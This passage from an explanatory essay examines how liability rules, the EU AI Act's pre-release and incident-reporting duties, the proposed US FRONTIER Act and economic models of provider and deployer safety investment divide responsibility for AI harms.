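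Supporters can reply that the $10 million is a real cost that someone will bear whatever the law says. The ARCH Act also limits the burden. It exempts universities and developers that have never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it makes those that release weights liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years. Legislators could go further and make developers pay only for danger that their model added to what people could already do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, does something similar by excluding information that anyone could find elsewhere from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't apply if the other source is itself a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model), so developers couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's.

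The third worry is that liability could take business away from independent software firms. If a developer must pay for disasters at a hospital that uses its model carelessly, it may prefer to run the hospital's software itself, where it would see more of what happened and could take better care. The ARCH Act makes this more likely, since a developer that has paid can claim a share back only from other developers. Letting the developer recover money from a careless deployer would make such takeovers less likely and give the deployer a reason to be careful.

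### Duties before release

Courts act after somebody has suffered harm, but the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties they must fulfil beforehand. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Article 53 covers nearly all such providers. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers don't have to supply the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

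Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that may pose systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Its transparency chapter contains a form for describing a model to regulators and customers. Under its safety chapter, providers of the riskiest models must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a study for CERRE, explains that the chapter also suggests collecting feedback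 from users and talking to people the model affects. Providers must give enough independent evaluators access to the model.

A provider can test whether its model can hack without seeing any customer's requests, and a regulator can ask for the results on the day of release. A provider that never ran the test would have to explain why, and being unable to see what its customers do would not be a valid reason.

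The FRONTIER Act would introduce similar duties in the United States. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. As in the chemical industry, the audits' effectiveness would depend largely on whether auditors checked actual safety or only the paperwork.

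These duties work less well for harms that arise from a particular setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, found that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs.

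Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may not know about a risk. Another company in the chain may be keeping it secret, that company may not know about it either, or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together. The information duties in Article 53 help mainly when a developer knows about a risk and would otherwise keep quiet. They would help less if a hospital combined a reliable model with a reliable records system and got dangerous advice because the two use different units for a drug's dose, since no test of the model alone would have found the mismatch.

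The Act also doesn't reliably identify which company should do the testing after somebody modifies a model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that whoever modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but people can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

### Telling others when something goes wrong

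Nobody can test for every setting, so the companies in a supply chain need to hear about failures. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant, built on a general-purpose model, tells a patient having a heart attack to wait until morning. If the assistant counts as a high-risk system, the Act requires the hospital to tell the assistant's maker immediately. The maker must report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days.

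Meyers and colleagues found that neither the hospital nor the maker then has to tell the model's provider about the failure. If the provider hears about it anyway, it has no specific duty to warn other companies that use the same model, so other hospitals could be using it without being warned. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but providers of models below that threshold don't have to, even if people have died.

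Legislators may have left this gap deliberately, to spare smaller providers from monitoring their customers. The gap also helps keep providers from learning what they complain they don't know. Passing on a report would take the maker very little effort, and the provider would learn of an outcome, the kind of knowledge it most often lacks.

CERRE's researchers, whose project Amazon and Microsoft supported, want companies to set up a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the suppliers will provide, so these contracts could also include a promise to share incident reports in both directions. A legal duty would be more reliable, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to sign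 such a promise.

The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a duty to report incidents, like a duty to report threats of violence, must be paired with a duty to look for them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. An agent's risks depend heavily on the accounts and tools a deployer gives it, and the risks can change while it works.

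### When only the deployer has duties

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how regulating only deployers could make AI less safe, even though deployers know the setting in which it is used.

In the simplest version, a provider first brings a product up to some level of safety, and a deployer then raises it further. Safer products earn more, and the companies agree in advance how to divide the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so two moderate improvements are cheaper than one large one. If the provider reaches safety level *a*, the deployer raises it to *b*, and the provider receives a share *d* of the revenue, their profits are

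provider: *db* − *a*²

deployer: (1 − *d*)*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

This calculation uses a value of one for the revenue from each unit of safety and for both companies' cost factors, as Laufer and colleagues do in their example. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the provider brings the product's safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

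Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. Because the deployer must meet this standard even if the provider does nothing, the provider cuts its own effort to zero, and its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer reaches exactly 0.49 alone and makes almost no profit. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A standard below that range changes nothing, because the provider would lose too much revenue by stopping work. A standard above 0.5 can't make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any split of revenue between the two companies, some weak standard reduces safety.

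Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part until the rules required it.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The theorem covers one provider and one deployer, with no competitors, and treats safety as a single number. It also assumes that customers reward safety and that everyone obeys the regulator. In practice, customers often can't tell how safe a product is, and deployers may break the rules.

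In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) changes some of these assumptions and gets a different answer. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies several competing firms, and a minimum standard for the firms never reduces the provider's investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to modeling costs, competition and bargaining in more detail.

The timing of the negotiation seems particularly important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies divide the revenue before the provider does any work, so the provider gains nothing by making the deployer's job easier. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it can charge more for a model that saves deployers safety work. A stricter standard makes that saving more valuable. Selling access to a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, while a long-term revenue-sharing agreement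 is closer to that of Laufer and colleagues.

Tsoy's model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, the provider may still invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. Very strict rules could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

No one has compared either model with the behaviour of real companies, but both support some minimum standard for providers. The EU's duties on model providers already apply, but it has delayed those on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. For now, this is the opposite of the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. In their numerical example with three uses of one AI model, regulating only the provider made all three slightly safer, though regulating the deployers as well improved the least safe use more.
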